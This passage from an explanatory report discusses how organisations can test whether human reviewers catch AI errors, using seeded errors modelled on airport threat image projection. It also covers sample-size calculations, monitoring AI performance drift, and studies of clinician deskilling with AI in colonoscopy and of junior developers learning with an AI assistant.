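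Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University, however, told AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, that he expects AI companies to be better placed "to immunize themselves from liability." A hospital has the most bargaining power before it buys a tool, so that is when it should insist on performance data, advance notice of updates and a commitment from the developer to pay its share of any damages.

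## Testing whether reviewers catch errors and keeping their skills up

An organisation can give reviewers time and authority and still not know whether they catch errors. Its log shows how often they override the AI, but a careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same override rate. Suppose the head-scan tool is wrong on 30 of 1,000 scans, and two radiologists each override it on 3% of them. One checks every scan carefully and overrides exactly the 30 wrong readings. The other overrides 30 readings at random, so she corrects about one error and makes about 29 right readings wrong. That leaves about 58 wrong readings, nearly twice as many as the tool produced on its own.

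Reviewers' own reports aren't enough to show whether they catch errors either. Few physicians in the heart-sound trial realised that the AI had become less reliable, and few analysts in the farming trial mentioned the agent when they explained choices it had influenced.

A second expert could recheck the outputs, but this takes a long time when errors are rare. If the AI is right 98% of the time, she would have to reread about 2,500 outputs to find 50 errors that the first reviewer could have caught. It is quicker to use seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real outputs to measure whether reviewers find them.

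### How airports test their screeners

Airports have the most experience with this method. Schwaninger and Wales trace its basic principle to earlier ideas about testing radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Software called threat image projection adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, she immediately learns whether it was fake. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without the fake item; otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

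The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate, the share of fake threats they find, falls below a threshold. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores, so it matters whether the scores measure how well screeners detect threats. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, examined 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years.

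They first tested reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck in which images they saw. They split each screener's results in two and checked whether people who did well on one half also did well on the other. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups roughly, but decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, need at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

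Reliability rises with the number of fake threats, but more and more slowly. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has:

new reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Going from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes almost four times as many images. The number that each screener had to see also doubled during the study:

| Reliability | Fake threats needed, first half-year | Fake threats needed, last half-year |
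|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The test became less informative because the average hit rate rose to around 90%, which left little room for screeners to differ. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since each library held only about 1,000 images. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners had seen too few fake threats for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8.

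Buser and colleagues then compared screeners' hit rates on fake threats with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items past the X-ray. Screeners found 79% of the real items. Hit rates on fake threats predicted this performance, and screeners whose rate was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. But screeners found a larger share of the fake threats than of the real items, so someone who finds 90% of the fakes will probably miss more than 10% of real threats.

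### Where the airport method falls short

Some fake threats look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 X-ray images containing fake threats. About one in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to the items around it. The odd angles made threats slightly easier to find. The researchers estimated that without them, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. The flaws were much more common among loose items in a tray (about 45% of images) than in bags (about 7%), so an airport could avoid many of them by choosing where to place the fakes.

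More seriously, the airport's data contain no usable false alarm rate. The system counted how often screeners rejected bags without a fake threat, but many of those bags broke other rules, such as those on liquids. A screener who rejected every bag would have a perfect hit rate. Some systems instead show images of complete bags prepared in advance, with and without threats, so testers can measure both misses and false alarms.

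The records can show when performance drops as well as how people rank. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre on security, describes a study of fake-threat data in which hit rates began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. An organisation that reviews AI output could likewise use seeded errors to decide how long a session should last.

### Setting up a test for AI review

The best errors to plant in a test are mistakes the AI has actually made, because invented ones may be easier to catch. A hospital could collect past scans that the tool got wrong and for which later evidence established the diagnosis. It should include bleeds that the tool missed, in roughly the proportion in which they occur. A law firm should include real cases cited for something they don't support, because an invented case can be exposed by a lookup in seconds and would teach the firm little.

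Reviewers should know that the organisation seeds errors, but not which outputs contain them. The seeded outputs should match the others in format, dates and position in the queue. Before the test starts, the organisation can ask a colleague to pick the seeded outputs out of a mixed pile without checking the content. If she does better than chance, something other than the errors is making them recognisable.

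A seeded error must never take effect. The head-scan tool's alert may call in a surgical team before the radiologist reports, so the hospital should not falsify a current patient's result. It can instead add old scans to the queue under invented identities and block any report on them from leaving the test system. A law firm can plant an error in a current memo if the software blocks the memo from being sent until the error is removed. Someone also needs to check the finished work against the list of seeded errors each day, in case the software fails.

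Reviewers should get the test result straight away. If the planted error replaced a genuine output, they should then review that output. Buser and colleagues pass on a warning that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake threat. Similarly, telling a radiologist that a reading they challenged isn't a test doesn't tell them whether the reading is right.

The test must also measure the false rejection rate, or reviewers could pass it by rejecting everything. One way is to mix in old cases on which the AI was right. Rechecking real overrides takes less work, because every false rejection is in the override log. If the tool is right on about 900 of 1,000 scans and radiologists override 85 readings, a panel has to reread only those 85. If the panel finds that 45 of the overrides replaced a right reading with a wrong one, the false rejection rate is 45 /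 900, or 5%. The panel should not know which reading came from the tool.

### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose radiologists catch 30 of 50 seeded errors. Their measured catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%, so the hospital can't tell whether they miss a quarter of errors or half. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d*, it needs about this many seeded errors:

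*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a catch rate near 60% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025, or about 370. If the hospital handles 400 scans a day and seeds errors at a rate of 1%, it gets four a day:

| Seeded errors | 95% interval if reviewers catch 60% | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% to 72% | 13 |
| 100 | 50% to 69% | 25 |
| 200 | 53% to 67% | 50 |
| 370 | 55% to 65% | 93 |

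These intervals are calculated as if every seeded error were independent evidence. If a few radiologists see most of the errors, or many radiologists see the same ones, the true uncertainty is larger.

The hospital can therefore measure its department in about three months, but not each radiologist. A radiologist who reads 72 scans a shift would see fewer than one seeded error per shift and would need over 500 shifts to see 370. Airport screeners saw an average of 345 fake threats in half a year because they look at so many bags. Most organisations should use seeded errors to judge their review process, and should avoid ranking or punishing individuals based on the results.

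Showing that review improves decisions takes even more data, since that depends on the ratio of the catch rate to the false rejection rate. Suppose radiologists catch 30 of 50 wrong readings and reject 10 of 200 right ones. Their catch rate is 12 times their false rejection rate, and with a 90% accurate tool, review helps if the ratio is above 9. But the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 6 to 23, so review might still be doing harm. With the same rates and 370 wrong and 1,000 right readings, the interval would run from just over 9 to about 16. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of false rejections, which is another reason to count them in the log of real overrides.

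### Does seeding flatter reviewers?

Seeding makes errors more common, and people miss a smaller share of what they are looking for when it appears more often. If the AI is wrong on 2% of outputs and the organisation adds errors to another 2%, reviewers see twice as many errors as usual. They may catch 60% of them during the test and a smaller share after it ends.

The objection is sound for a test that stops after a month. It is much weaker if seeding is permanent, because reviewers then always work under the conditions of the test. Airports do this deliberately, hoping that frequent fake threats will keep screeners alert to real ones. But reviewers who expect more errors may also reject more correct outputs, so an organisation has to watch whether the rate of wrong rejections rises along with the rate of caught errors.

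The hospital can also directly measure how the error rate affects detection by seeding errors at different rates. If reviewers catch 60% of errors when 4% of outputs contain one and 50% when 1% do, they would probably catch fewer than half without seeding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, the hospital would need about 385 seeded errors at each rate, which would take 24 days at the higher rate and 96 at the lower.

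Buser and colleagues advise airports to keep running covert tests alongside the projected images, partly because the images test only one part of the screener's job. A law firm could similarly have a partner occasionally send a colleague a flawed memo in the ordinary way, outside the system that seeds errors. The colleague would have to notice the flaw, decide whom to tell, and make sure the memo went no further.

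### What only the organisation can see

Seeded errors test the reviewers, but the AI can also get worse, and one reviewer sees too few cases to notice. Suppose the head-scan tool's error rate rises from 4% to 6%. A radiologist who reads 72 scans a shift would see about four wrong readings instead of three. The hospital handles 12,000 scans a month, and later evidence might establish the diagnosis for 2,000 of them. Errors among those 2,000 would rise from about 80 to 120, which the hospital could detect because chance alone would seldom move the count by more than 17.

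*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, recommends tracking more than overall accuracy, including how well the AI's confidence matches its results, alert and override rates, the burden of false positives, follow-up investigations and patient outcomes, with separate figures for different patient groups and types of equipment. An average can hide a local failure. If an update cuts the tool's error rate from 4% to 2% at four of five equally sized hospitals but raises it from 4% to 12% at the fifth, the overall rate stays at 4%.

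The review also recommends that hospitals approve each update against criteria set in advance and be able to return to the old version. An update is a good time to repeat the seeded test, since a more accurate AI requires better reviewers.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a problem that routine use did not reveal. Outside researchers tested a sepsis prediction model that hospitals had already deployed. They found that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would assign the higher risk to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Clinicians can recognise a prediction that plainly contradicts the patient in front of them, but they had not detected that the model's estimates had drifted across patients as a group.

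Few published projects describe any arrangement for catching this. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a short news article, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system afterwards. Some hospitals may have had one without reporting it. Even if these 12 were a random sample, up to about a quarter of all deployments could have such a mechanism. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reports that evidence on specific ways to monitor clinical AI is sparse, so there is also little guidance to follow.

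### Whether doctors lose skill when they use AI

Bainbridge warned that people who oversee automation lose the skill to do the work themselves. The best-known evidence on whether AI has this effect comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use it to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

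In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

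The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and motivated without it. That could happen within three months, but it would be surprising if doctors with an average of 27.6 years of experience forgot how to recognise an adenoma so quickly. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination did not change.

Something other than AI may also have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as would happen if their earlier rates had been high by chance. In examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients,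 a lower rate than before AI was introduced. A change in patients or workload could explain that more easily than lost skill alone.

Later studies have not found the same decline. In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

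| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. This is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish result. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%. Less experienced doctors had practised for another 17 months by the last period, which could have offset a loss of skill. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may lower unaided performance only while doctors are still using it.

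*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers conditions closer to those in Poland. A Japanese centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers analysed 4,712 patients over three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. But this was a single centre, and three years of ordinary practice could have offset some loss of skill. Together, the studies justify regularly measuring how doctors perform without AI, but they don't show that AI generally makes experienced doctors worse.

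### Whether beginners learn less with AI

People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill to check it. Anthropic tested this in a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software developers, who had to write two features with a programming library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help or for the finished code. All the developers then took a quiz without AI.

Developers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had written the code by hand. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap was on questions about finding and explaining faults in code, the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The group without AI had run into more errors during the task, and Anthropic suggests that fixing these errors taught them how to debug.

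How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Seven developers who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who handed it the entire task averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more capable or curious ones may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so the trial can't show whether the gap would last for months or close with experience.

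### Ways to preserve skill

After the Polish colonoscopy study, experts called for performance monitoring, training and regular practice without AI, according to The Decoder. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI after its introduction, far more unaided practice than most organisations would schedule, but their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it. In the Japanese study, where half the rooms had no AI, detection did not fall. Neither study included doctors who used AI all the time, so neither can show how much the unaided work helped.

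Another problem with practice on live cases is that, if the AI improves decisions, patients seen on days without it get worse care. A hospital could instead have radiologists read a set of old scans without the tool every few months and tell them the diagnoses afterwards. Nobody's treatment would depend on the answers, and the hospital could see from the scores whether unaided accuracy was falling.

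Rotating staff between reviewing AI output and doing the work themselves may help them stay attentive as well as keep their skills. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed position about every 20 minutes. That interval suits a job in which concentration fades quickly, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many weeks a radiologist can spend on review before she gets worse at reading scans herself.

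Budzyń and colleagues also mention cognitive forcing as a possible remedy, such as having people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's output, but neither they nor the trials described earlier tested whether it preserves skill. An organisation could find out by randomly assigning some staff to judge first and comparing everyone's unaided accuracy after six months. A colonoscopy trial would need at least 820 unaided examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the Polish one.

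An organisation may also want to know whether professionals understand work that an AI helped them produce. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is experimentally requiring every submission to its 2027 edition to include a video of an author explaining the work, though authors may still use AI. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

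A law firm could use the same idea and ask a lawyer to explain an AI-drafted memo without the text in front of her. But a prepared explanation is weak evidence of understanding, since most analysts in the farming trial could repeat the agent's arguments. Questions she hasn't seen would be a better test, such as which fact would change the advice if it were false.
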